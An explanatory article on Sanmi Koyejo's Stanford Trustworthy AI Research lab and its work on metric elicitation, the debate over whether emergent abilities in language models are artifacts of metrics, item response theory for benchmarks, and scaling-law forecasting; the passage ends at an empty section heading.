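# Sanmi Koyejo and the Stanford Trustworthy AI Research (STAIR) lab

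## Koyejo, the lab and the early work on choosing metrics

Sanmi (Oluwasanmi) Koyejo is a computer scientist who leads the Stanford Trustworthy AI Research (STAIR) lab. He studies how to measure what AI systems can do and how far people can rely on them. He earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at the University of Texas, worked for three years at Stanford as a research associate in psychology, and then started a lab at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, according to The Africa I Know's interview *Sanmi Koyejo*. He became an associate professor there, spent time at Google while on leave, and moved to Stanford in 2022. Koyejo's *Bio* lists him as an assistant professor at Stanford and adjunct associate professor at Illinois, and describes the Google job as research scientist at Google DeepMind. He also co-founded the security company Virtue AI, and Meta hired him in June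 2026, according to TIME's *Sanmi Koyejo* (2026).

In 2021 Koyejo received a Sloan Fellowship, the Skip Ellis Early Career Award and a five-year CAREER grant from the US National Science Foundation. Seidlitz (2021) puts the grant at $625,000 in *Koyejo's NSF CAREER Award to Shape Probabilistic Models for Neuroscience*. In 2025 he received the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers, which Duong (2025) describes as the US government's highest honour for early-career researchers. Since 2021 he has been president of Black in AI, which mentors and supports Black AI researchers. He puts its membership at roughly 5,000 in Stanford Engineering's *Sanmi Koyejo*. He also sits on the board of the foundation that runs NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and was general co-chair of the 2022 meeting.

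### The STAIR lab

Trustworthy machine learning is research on making models fair, private, robust and reliable as well as accurate. In the health-care projects Koyejo described to Stanford Engineering, for example, a model has to work in rural and city hospitals whose patients differ a great deal. Its predictions should not be systematically wrong for one group of patients, and the hospitals should not have to hand over their records to the people who build it.

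The lab is fairly large for an academic group. Its team page lists six postdoctoral researchers and sixteen doctoral students, along with visiting, master's and undergraduate students. In *Research Topics*, the lab sorts its work into three themes. The first, AI measurement science, covers evaluation and predicting what models will be able to do. The second, trustworthy AI and society, covers fairness, privacy and learning from human preferences. The third is applications in health care, policy and industry, such as a review in the medical journal JAMA of how researchers test language models for medical use.

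A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule, called the metric, that turns a model's outputs into a score, such as the percentage of questions it gets right. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a metric can score single tokens or only the finished answer. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts text) or its score from its size, data or computing power. Developers want such formulas because training a large model is expensive and they would like to know beforehand how well it will perform.

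Stanford Trustworthy AI Research lists funding from public agencies (the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health), private foundations (Sloan and MacArthur) and AI companies (Google Research, Microsoft Research and OpenAI). Microsoft and Google also supply computing. Companies that sell AI models therefore help pay for research on how to judge them, and one of the lab's prize-winning papers tests OpenAI's GPT models. The list gives no amounts, so it is hard to tell how much the lab depends on any one company. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, is also a funder. Schmidt Sciences' *Sanmi Koyejo* describes a project to add choices made before and during training, such as the mix of data and the use of synthetic text, to the formulas that predict a model's performance and safety.

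### Finding a metric by comparison

Koyejo's early work on metrics concerned classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes such as sick and healthy. A classifier for a disease can miss a sick patient or raise a false alarm over a healthy one. The confusion matrix is a table that counts both kinds of error and both kinds of correct answer, and most common metrics for classifiers are formulas over its entries. Every such formula gives a weight to each kind of error, and accuracy weights them equally.

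Suppose screening test A finds 90 of 100 sick patients and raises 200 false alarms, while test B, on the same people, finds 80 and raises 50. B has higher accuracy, with 70 errors against 210, but A has higher recall, the share of sick patients found. Choosing A means accepting 150 more false alarms to catch 10 more patients, so a doctor who prefers A considers one missed case worse than 15 false alarms, while a doctor who prefers B considers it less bad.

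Most people would struggle to name that figure, but they can say which of two tests they would rather use. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in 2019, describes a method based on such choices, called metric elicitation. A person compares pairs of classifiers, and an algorithm chooses each new pair to narrow down the weights behind the person's choices.

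The search is easiest to follow in the form that Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) used in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*. They write the metric as

score = a × TN + (1 − a) × TP

where TP is the share of all cases that are sick and correctly flagged, TN is the share that are healthy and correctly cleared, and a lies between 0 and 1. A missed case then costs 1 − a and a false alarm costs a. A ratio of 15 to 1 means a = 1/16, or 0.0625.

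What makes the search short is that a is also a threshold. Take a patient whose probability of being sick is p. Clearing her carries an expected cost of p × (1 − a), and flagging her carries (1 − p) × a. Flagging is the cheaper choice exactly when p is at least a. The best classifier for a given person therefore flags everyone whose probability reaches that person's own a, and to find the preferred threshold is to find the weights. The procedure runs like this:

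1. Fit a model to past cases, so that it gives each patient a probability of being sick.
2. Start with all thresholds from 0 to 1 and cut the range into four equal parts, at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Compute the confusion matrix for each of the five.
3. Show the person the four pairs of neighbours and record which one of each pair she prefers.
4. Keep the half of the range that holds the peak of her preferences.
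5. Repeat within that half until the range is narrower than a set tolerance, and take its midpoint.

For example, suppose a doctor considers one missed case exactly as bad as 15 false alarms. Her answers in the first three rounds cut the range to 0 to 0.5, then 0 to 0.25, then 0 to 0.125. In the fourth round she prefers the middle threshold, so the search keeps the middle half of the range, 0.031 to 0.094. The fifth round narrows it to 0.047 to 0.078, whose midpoint, 0.0625, corresponds to her 15-to-1 ratio. With a tolerance of 0.05, the search takes five rounds, or 20 comparisons.

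Throwing away half the range each time is safe only if her preferences climb to a single peak and then fall. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that they do, using the shape of the set of confusion matrices that classifiers can achieve. Picking at random between two classifiers can produce any point between their confusion matrices, so the set is convex, and under the paper's assumptions a weighted sum has only one best point on its edge. They also show that the number of comparisons grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the tolerance, and that no method can improve on that rate. Halving the tolerance takes one more round of four comparisons. The number per round could still be reduced, because if a person never makes a mistake, her two middle answers are enough to decide which half to keep.

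The proofs depend on several assumptions. The person must care only about the confusion matrix, which leaves out matters such as how easy a model is to explain. Her metric must be a weighted sum of the entries or a ratio of two such sums. The ratio form, which covers the widely used F1 score, needs a second search, for the worst classifier instead of the best. The estimated probabilities must approach the true ones as data grow, and patients must not cluster at a single probability. She may answer wrongly, but only when she finds the two classifiers nearly equal. The resulting error in the weights grows with the square root of the margin within which she cannot tell two classifiers apart, so a margin of 0.0001 can leave an error of the order of 0.01, times constants that depend on the data.

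Limited data was the bigger problem in the experiments. Hiranandani and colleagues simulated the doctor with 28 sets of weights, expressed as angles, and checked how often the search failed to recover them within a given tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.02 radians, it failed 57% of the time on a dataset of 19,020 records and 79% of the time on a breast cancer dataset of 569. At 0.11 radians, about six degrees, the failure rates fell to zero and 7%. Those figures come from one setting of the underlying probability model. With the other setting they tried, the failure rates at 0.11 radians were 7% and 43%. A dataset with few patients yields a limited number of distinct confusion matrices to show the doctor, and the search gets stuck at the nearest one. With a small hospital dataset, one should probably expect no more than a rough estimate of the doctor's weights.

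### Fairness, and a test with people

A person may also care about how errors fall across groups, say between men and women. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extended the method to this case. They write the cost of a classifier as

cost = (1 − λ) × weighted errors + λ × weighted gaps between groups

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much fairness counts against overall performance. The gaps are differences in error rates between each pair of groups. That leaves three things to find, and the procedure finds them one after another by choosing pairs of classifiers that isolate each.

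It starts with classifiers whose error rates are the same in every group, so all gaps are zero and the answers depend only on the error weights. To find the gap weights, it gives some groups a classifier that assigns everyone in them the same label. This fixes in advance which group has the higher rate of each error, so the absolute values drop out of the formula and the earlier search works again. To find λ, it uses random guessing for every group but one and searches over a single number.

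The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of error types times the number of pairs of groups. This growth is slow in theory, but with two classes, two groups and the tolerance of 0.001 used in the experiments, the paper's formula still gives about 550 comparisons. Relaxing the tolerance to 0.05 reduces this to about 250. In many of these, a doctor would have to judge systems that nobody would deploy, such as one that calls every woman healthy. The method also requires that the groups do not overlap and that the designer knows them beforehand, which is awkward if, for instance, sex and race both matter.

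The authors tested the procedure on simulated preferences, and it recovered weights close to the true ones. They also used the recovered metrics to rank 100 classifiers on each of four real datasets. These rankings matched the true ones almost perfectly, and more closely than rankings from standard metrics did. The results are good evidence that the algebra works but weak evidence about how the procedure would work with people, because the simulated judges had preferences of exactly the form that the method assumes.

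Ali and colleagues tested the simpler method with ten people on a cancer diagnosis task. They showed participants pairs of confusion matrices as flow charts and bar charts, and ran the search with a tolerance of 0.05. Everyone thought a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm, but the search put the ratio at about 2 to 1 for two people, 6 or 7 to 1 for six, and 31 to 1 for two. With those weights, eight of the ten would choose test B from the example above, and two would choose test A.

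To check the results, the researchers gave each person fifteen more random pairs. The recovered metric predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's choices, and more than 85% for nine of the ten. Ali and colleagues point out that the study had no baseline. Giving everybody a ratio of 7 to 1 might have predicted the choices nearly as well. The participants were also all between 25 and 28 years old, and half reported no knowledge of health care, so the results are weak evidence of what doctors want. In the interviews afterwards, which are perhaps more informative, nobody could say with full confidence how many times worse a missed cancer was, and the participants agreed that comparing two systems was easier than putting a number on it.

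The ranking of tests A and B depends on the metric. B ranks first on accuracy, A ranks first on recall, and either can rank first on a weighted metric, depending on who chooses the weights. Koyejo told The Africa I Know that he likes to think about "the quantities we choose to focus on" and how those choices affect the way researchers understand a problem. The lab's later work on language models, beginning with the 2023 paper on emergent abilities, also starts from the idea that a score reflects a choice made by whoever designed the measurement.

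## The 2023 paper on emergent abilities and the dispute since

By 2022 researchers could predict a language model's loss quite well from its size, but its scores on some tasks seemed less predictable. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, on a benchmark of short arithmetic problems, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stay close to zero until about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size) and then rise sharply. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rise sharply only at 68 billion.

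The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat guessing at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed.

This worried people concerned with safety, because testing small models is a cheap way to predict what a larger one will do. If a dangerous skill emerges the way the ability to do sums did, every small model will fail the test, and the skill will be found only after somebody has built a large model that has it. Wei and colleagues mention inadvertent deception and harmful content among the risks that could emerge this way.

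They also suspected that scoring partly explained the jumps. Exact-match accuracy gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise, so it can hide gradual progress on long answers. On six tasks with sharp jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores stayed flat. They considered this explanation incomplete because jumps also occur on classification tasks and because they could not predict from the loss at what model size a jump would come.

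### How a metric can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that suspicion into a mathematical model and tested it. They start from a scaling law for the loss on each token:

loss = (N / c)^α, with α < 0

where N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct token, so

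p = exp(−loss)

and p rises smoothly towards 1 as models grow. Now suppose that an answer is L tokens long and that errors on different tokens are independent, which the authors admit is false but close enough for their purpose. Then

exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

token edit distance ≈ L × (1 − p)

Token edit distance is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, so lower is better. For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics give:

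| Chance p of a correct token | Exact-match accuracy | Token edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Both metrics score the same outputs. The weakest model gets half its tokens right, but its accuracy alone makes it look almost unable to do the task.

A small test makes this worse. With 20 questions, the weakest model has a (1 − 0.031)^20, or about 53%, chance of getting none right and scoring zero, like a model with no ability. With 1,000 questions, it would get about 31 right.

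Some published figures fit this account fairly well. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes accuracies on three-digit addition of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Per tenfold increase in size, accuracy rises by about 21 percentage points between the first two models and 64 between the last two, which looks like a sudden acceleration. But if each answer is three tokens long, the per-token accuracy p is the cube root of these figures, or 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. The gain in p per tenfold increase is then 0.64 in the first interval and 0.44 in the second, so progress on single tokens slows down. This calculation is rough because the digits of a sum depend on each other through carrying.

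Multiple-choice tests have a different problem because the usual metric gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, a model that raises its probability for the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from 0 to 1 on that question. Its Brier score, the squared gap between that probability and 1, only falls from 0.26 to 0.24.

### The three tests

The authors first tested the four GPT-3 models that outsiders could then use, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy showed the familiar jump as models got larger, while edit distance on the same outputs improved more steadily. With more test questions, every model scored above chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L implies. However, the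 test covered only four sizes, and the largest model is 26 times the size of the next one, so no metric can show whether the ability rose smoothly between those two.

They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. If the jumps were a property of the models, they should appear under most reasonable metrics. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench showed possible emergence. Exact string match and the all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the jumps in a list that Wei had labelled by hand. Heavy use of those two metrics does not explain this share, because BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to the same task and the jumps did not appear under the others. The researchers also rescored the LaMDA models, whose outputs were public, and the jumps they checked under the multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score.

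Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, an "ability" to reconstruct images appeared suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed the same effect when they got credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that the metric created any particular jump in a language model.

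Schaeffer and colleagues write that their paper does not claim large language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some of those claimed earlier appear to be mirages. They could not query several of the models behind the earlier claims, including PaLM and Gopher. They also accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and that human judgment may have thresholds.

The publicity was bolder than the paper. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news item from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, dropped the question mark from the paper's title. It quotes Schaeffer as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric" and that "we should be able to see it coming", referring to artificial general intelligence. The second remark goes well beyond the evidence, which concerns arithmetic, a set of benchmark tasks and some small vision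 networks. The item also reports that 25 of 29 metrics show no emergence, counts that differ from those in the conference paper.

### Whether jumps survive a change of metric

Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that gives 2724 is one edit away but wrong by 7,000. This is a good reason not to grade arithmetic by edit distance, but it weakens the 2023 paper's argument less. That argument requires only a quantity, such as the probability p, that changes steadily with model size and can be used to calculate accuracy.

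The critics' complaint about the plots seems stronger. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo show the results from their larger test set on a logarithmic axis, where a climb from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as one from 1% to 10%. The climb is still steep on an ordinary axis, even though the extra questions show that small models can do a few of the sums and the formula p^L offers a possible reason for the steepness.

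Berti and colleagues also think the 2023 paper's authors set the bar for emergence in BIG-Bench too high. The paper's authors divide the gap between a model family's best and worst scores by the typical change in score between neighbouring sizes, and according to the survey they require a value above 100. Four models of increasing size scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5. A lower bar might well add metrics to the five, but Wei's hand-labelled list, which does not depend on the bar, contains only four.

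The survey lists several tasks on which performance still jumps when answers get partial credit, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. The translation case is weak evidence because it relies on BLEU, a score for overlapping sequences of words. Simulations in the 2023 paper show that BLEU itself drops sharply when the error rate rises a little.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) has better evidence. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, tested them at intervals on twelve benchmarks, and compared them by training loss instead of size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. Those four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are sets of exam questions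 in English and Chinese respectively, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems.

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score (here summed over all four options) began to fall earlier, but they argue that this early drop was not meaningful progress. A model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, so a model can halve its score without learning any answers. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as real improvement, and the threshold remains by that standard. They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results of 2023 and conclude that only the largest model beat guessing, though this depends on their assumption about how the scores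 had been scaled.

This is probably the most direct challenge to the claim that continuous metrics remove emergence, though it supports a late start followed by a gradual climb rather than a leap. RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, showed no threshold, which suggests that the threshold on other tests doesn't merely mark the point at which models learn to answer in that format. The evidence from the maths problems is weaker because Du and colleagues report only exact match for them, which is the metric in dispute.

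Later evidence is mixed. The survey by Berti and colleagues describes two relevant studies. Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. Below a certain model size, or a certain share of biographies, the models memorised almost none of the biographical facts. This transition also appeared in the loss, which is continuous. Sun and Wang (2025) studied two public leaderboards, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Both results could easily be true, because an average over thousands of varied questions can hide jumps on individual skills.

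### Luck in training

Most of these studies plot one model at each size. Two models of the same size trained on the same data can still differ, because training starts from random numbers and takes the data in random order. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained at least 200 small models at each size on counting and addition, then tested them on longer sequences than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one for models that had learned the skill and one for those that had not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size.

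This can make a gradual change look like a threshold. Suppose 20%, 60% and 90% of runs succeed at three model sizes. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 43% chance of seeing a failure followed by two successes, and will probably conclude that the skill emerges at the middle size. The developer also has a 29% chance of seeing two failures and then a success, which would suggest that the skill emerges at the largest size.

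Zhao and colleagues also tested existing language models from the Qwen2.5 family. They randomly reset the final layers 80 times and continued training on news text with some MMLU questions mixed in. With 10% MMLU questions, runs of the half-billion-parameter model split into two clusters, one near 0% accuracy and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached at least roughly the level of guessing every time. The two clusters were also visible in the loss, so exact scoring had not created them. But the split largely reflected whether a model could produce a valid multiple-choice answer, a rather modest ability. Resetting part of a finished model is also only a substitute for training many large models from scratch, which would be very expensive.

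The most recent challenge is to the premise that p rises smoothly. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed Pythia models, a public family with saved copies from many points in training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The timing of this jump varied from run to run, and it came earlier on average in larger models.

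Baherwani and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. Attention heads are the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. At the jump, several heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing it on the relevant tokens. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns of 16 heads into the model saved just before the jump, that model recovered most of the missing performance. This is stronger evidence of a real change than any curve of scores, because it identifies what changed and shows that the change affects performance.

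However, it does not quite refute the 2023 paper. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo wrote about differences between models of different sizes, while these jumps occur during a single model's training. Each measurement also used a single prompt. If many small skills each appear suddenly but at different times, the average over a benchmark can still rise smoothly.

### Forecasting a score before training

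For many purposes a nearly correct answer is worthless. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a bank cannot use a sum with one wrong digit. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute depends on whether a metric reflects mastery of the task, as well as on its mathematical form. If users need the whole answer to be right, the exact-match curve describes what they will experience, and reporting edit distance instead does not help them.

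A smooth metric can still help the developer if it allows a forecast. With five-token answers, accuracy passes 50% when p, the probability of getting each token right, reaches 0.87, so a developer who knows how p grows with model size can work out in advance how large a model has to be. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei puts the difficulty of extrapolating from smaller models first among the reasons why emergence is notable, and the dispute seems best argued on that point. A curve can look smooth afterwards and still have been hard to forecast. The 2023 paper explains the scores of models that already existed, but it does not use small models to predict the score of a larger one.

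Attempts at such forecasts have had mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) concludes from earlier studies' data that most tasks have no predictable scaling law, at least with current methods. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but do not remove it. By contrast, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy often follows a simple power law in computing power when developers hold the training set-up fixed. A company that controls its own training runs may therefore make more accurate forecasts than an outsider comparing models from different companies.

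Koyejo's lab itself found a reason why forecasting is hard. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and followed each question through the steps that turn a probability into a score:

1. Take the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write.
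2. Divide it by the total probability of the listed options, so that the options add up to 1.
3. Give the model 1 if the correct option comes out highest and 0 otherwise.

At each step they measured how closely the result for each question correlated with the computing power used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the first step, only 40% after the second, and fewer still after the third. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

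The wrong options make multiple-choice scores harder to predict. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the correct one of four options. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. Predicting the score therefore also requires predicting how the model divides probability among the wrong options, and larger models often give more probability to those too. Averaging over many questions does not cancel the effect, because a shift between two wrong options matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct one.

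This result qualifies the 2023 paper's suggestion that continuous metrics would probably give better forecasts. The Brier score is continuous, but it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, and switching to it did not restore the lost correlation. The 2024 paper suggests fitting a separate trend for each wrong option on each question. It reports some signs that this might work, but for any given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. It leaves open whether anyone can fit such trends and extrapolate them accurately.

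## Measuring what models can do, 2024 to 2026

To forecast a benchmark score, a developer needs scores that are comparable from one test to the next. Plain averages often aren't, because some sets of questions are easier than others. A model that gets 80% on an easy set may be weaker than a model that gets 60% on a harder one. Exam boards have dealt with this problem for decades, since pupils who sit different versions of a paper need comparable marks. Much of the lab's recent work borrows their methods.

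### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate a test taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. The simplest, the Rasch model, gives each test taker one number, θ, and each question one number, z. The chance of a right answer is

p = σ(θ − z), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance on a question with z = 0 and a 27% chance on one with z = 2. A weaker model, with θ = 0, gets 88% right on an easy test where every question has z = −2, so it appears to beat the stronger model's 73% on questions with z = 0. Anyone who knows the difficulties can calculate both abilities from the scores and rank the models correctly.

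The difficulties come from a stage called calibration. Researchers give the questions to many models, record every right and wrong answer in a table, and look for the difficulties that make the table most probable. A second stage, adaptive testing, then measures a new model with few questions:

1. Start with a guess at θ.
2. Ask the question with the largest p × (1 − p), which measures how much its answer will narrow the estimate.
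3. Update θ from all the answers so far.
4. Repeat until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out.

The product in step 2 is largest when p is 0.5, so the best question is one the model has an even chance of getting right. Fifty such questions give a standard error of about 0.28 on θ. It would take about 260 questions that the model gets right 95% of the time to reach the same precision.

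Calibration takes the most work, because many models have to answer every new question. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) instead predict a question's difficulty from its text. They use a language model to turn each question, with a short description of its dataset, into a list of 4,096 numbers, and fit a linear formula from those numbers to difficulty. The method is called "amortized" because the work of fitting the formula is spread over all later questions. On 22 datasets, with 172 models and 217,268 questions, the predicted difficulties explained the models' answers about as well as difficulties from ordinary calibration.

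Adaptive testing needed 53% fewer questions on average than random selection, and up to 86% fewer. The test takers in that experiment were simulated, so the figures show how many questions the method saves when the theory is right. Another comparison gives IRT a bigger advantage, because its baseline, the average score, predicts the same probability for every question and so cannot identify which ones a model will get right. Abilities estimated from 50 questions predicted the answers to 50 others with an AUC of 0.78, against 0.5 for the average score. AUC is the chance that a right answer had a higher predicted probability than a wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5.

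A fairer test used 100-question subsets chosen to be easy or hard. The IRT estimates stayed close to the ability measured on the full dataset, while the averages were often far from it.

### Whether one ability is enough

A Rasch model assumes that each test taker has a single ability and that questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. But a programming question may be easier than a legal one for a model trained mostly on code, and harder for another model. Some of the questions may also have been in a new model's training data, which makes them easier for that model alone. In both cases, using the old difficulty estimates gives a misleading estimate of the model's ability.

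On the first point, Truong and colleagues report that the AUC on held-out answers was 0.83 with a single ability per model across all 22 datasets and 0.87 with a separate ability for each dataset. They conclude that one ability explains the answers well, since the extra abilities help only a little. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same experiments show that question difficulty accounts for much of the predictive power. A formula that includes question difficulty will predict well even if it treats ability crudely.

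The lab later tested the single-ability assumption more directly. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures of ability using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. They preferred the structure that gives each model a general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark. They called the single-ability assumption untenable, but also found a strong general factor that stayed stable whichever questions they sampled. Their ranking of the models by this factor, which controlled for who submitted the models and how they were tuned, correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard. However, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A single number therefore seems adequate for sorting models roughly but poor for picking the best one.

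It is unclear what the general factor measures. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis independent of the lab, argues that the "capabilities" researchers extract from benchmark scores are often just proxies for model size. Kearns's alternative statistical model explicitly includes size, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar tasks better than an existing scaling-law method. The lab's own results are consistent with Kearns's argument. For 67 models whose training compute was known, Truong and colleagues predicted ability from compute alone and got an AUC of 0.82 on models and questions left out of the fit.

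If θ largely measures scale, it is useful for forecasting but a poor test of whether a model can reason.

### Scaling laws with fewer questions

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, put a scaling law inside IRT:

θ = a × log(training compute) + b

score = average over the questions of σ(d × (θ − z))

Here a and b describe the model being trained, while z and d describe the question. The new term d, called discrimination, sets how sharply a question separates stronger from weaker models. Suppose ability starts at −1 and rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in compute. On a question with z = 2 and d = 1, the chance of success goes from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%, so the score rises unevenly even though ability rises by the same amount each time.

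The paper also includes a version called Beta-IRT, which replaces right-or-wrong answers with probabilities, such as the probability a model gives to the correct option. This is in line with the lab's earlier argument about continuous metrics. In simulations of the simpler model, Beta-IRT recovered question difficulties accurately from two test takers, while the right-or-wrong version needed at least 64. However, the simulated probabilities typically differed from the formula's values by only 0.01, so each one nearly determines θ − z. Real models are unlikely to follow the formula so closely.

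In the main experiment, the researchers tried to predict which mixture of training data would produce the best model. They used an existing suite of models trained on 25 data mixtures at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. The suite included 6,612 checkpoints (copies of the models saved during training), which had answered 37,682 multiple-choice questions from 10 benchmarks. The researchers calibrated the questions on five mixtures. For the other 20, they estimated ability from 50 questions per benchmark and extrapolated from smaller models to the largest size. They then counted how many of the 190 pairs of these mixtures they had ranked correctly.

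On three benchmarks, including MMLU, Beta-IRT matched a traditional scaling law fitted to the same kind of probabilities. On four others it did better than every other method tried, and on the remaining three it found no useful trend. The paper attributes the lack of a trend to questions that are too similar in difficulty, which leaves little to gain from choosing among them. On the reading test BoolQ, for example, difficulties have a standard deviation of 0.19, against 0.55 on ARC Challenge.

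The paper reports a 99.9% reduction in questions, from 37,682 to 50. But the budget was 50 questions per benchmark, so the ten benchmarks required 500, a reduction of 98.7%. Both figures also assume a one-time calibration on existing answers. If the five calibration mixtures have a fifth of the checkpoints, and all their answers had to be generated for the study, the whole study would need about 21% of the original answers, a reduction of 79%. The 98.7% reduction applies to a group that reuses an existing calibration.

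The method also reduces the amount of testing needed. Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) describes it as reducing training demands, but a developer still has to train all the small models before testing them.

The experiment only partly answers the objection that questions may behave differently for new models. The twenty test mixtures had not been used in the calibration, but they came from the same suite, and no model had more than a billion parameters. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that question difficulties may not carry over to different test conditions and that the method needs established benchmarks. They recommend the method as a complement to traditional scaling laws.

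### Repeated attempts

Developers can also spend computing power after training, by letting a model try the same problem many times. Earlier researchers had found that minus the logarithm of the average success rate over a set of problems is roughly a × k^(−b), a power law in the number of attempts, k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that this is puzzling, because the chance of failing every attempt at any single problem falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1, that is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.003% after 100.

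The mix of problems explains this. Suppose their success probabilities, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of failing all k attempts, (1 − p)^k, is then 1 / (k + 1), so the failure rate is about 9% after 10 attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts cuts failures only about tenfold, because the easier problems are solved early and further progress depends on a shrinking group of very hard ones.

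Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). They checked the pattern on 128 competition maths problems, where single problems followed the exponential curve and the average followed the power law. The result also helps with forecasting, because one can estimate the spread of success probabilities from a limited number of attempts and use it to calculate the rest of the curve. On synthetic data, this cut the relative error in b by about a factor of ten compared with fitting a line to the curve.

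The item response paper also tested its method on repeated attempts, using 12 models and 120 questions. With 50 attempts per question, the method beat the traditional estimate for nearly every combination of model and benchmark. But the researchers had first removed questions that models almost never solve, and those questions determine the curve when k is large.

### Finding faulty questions

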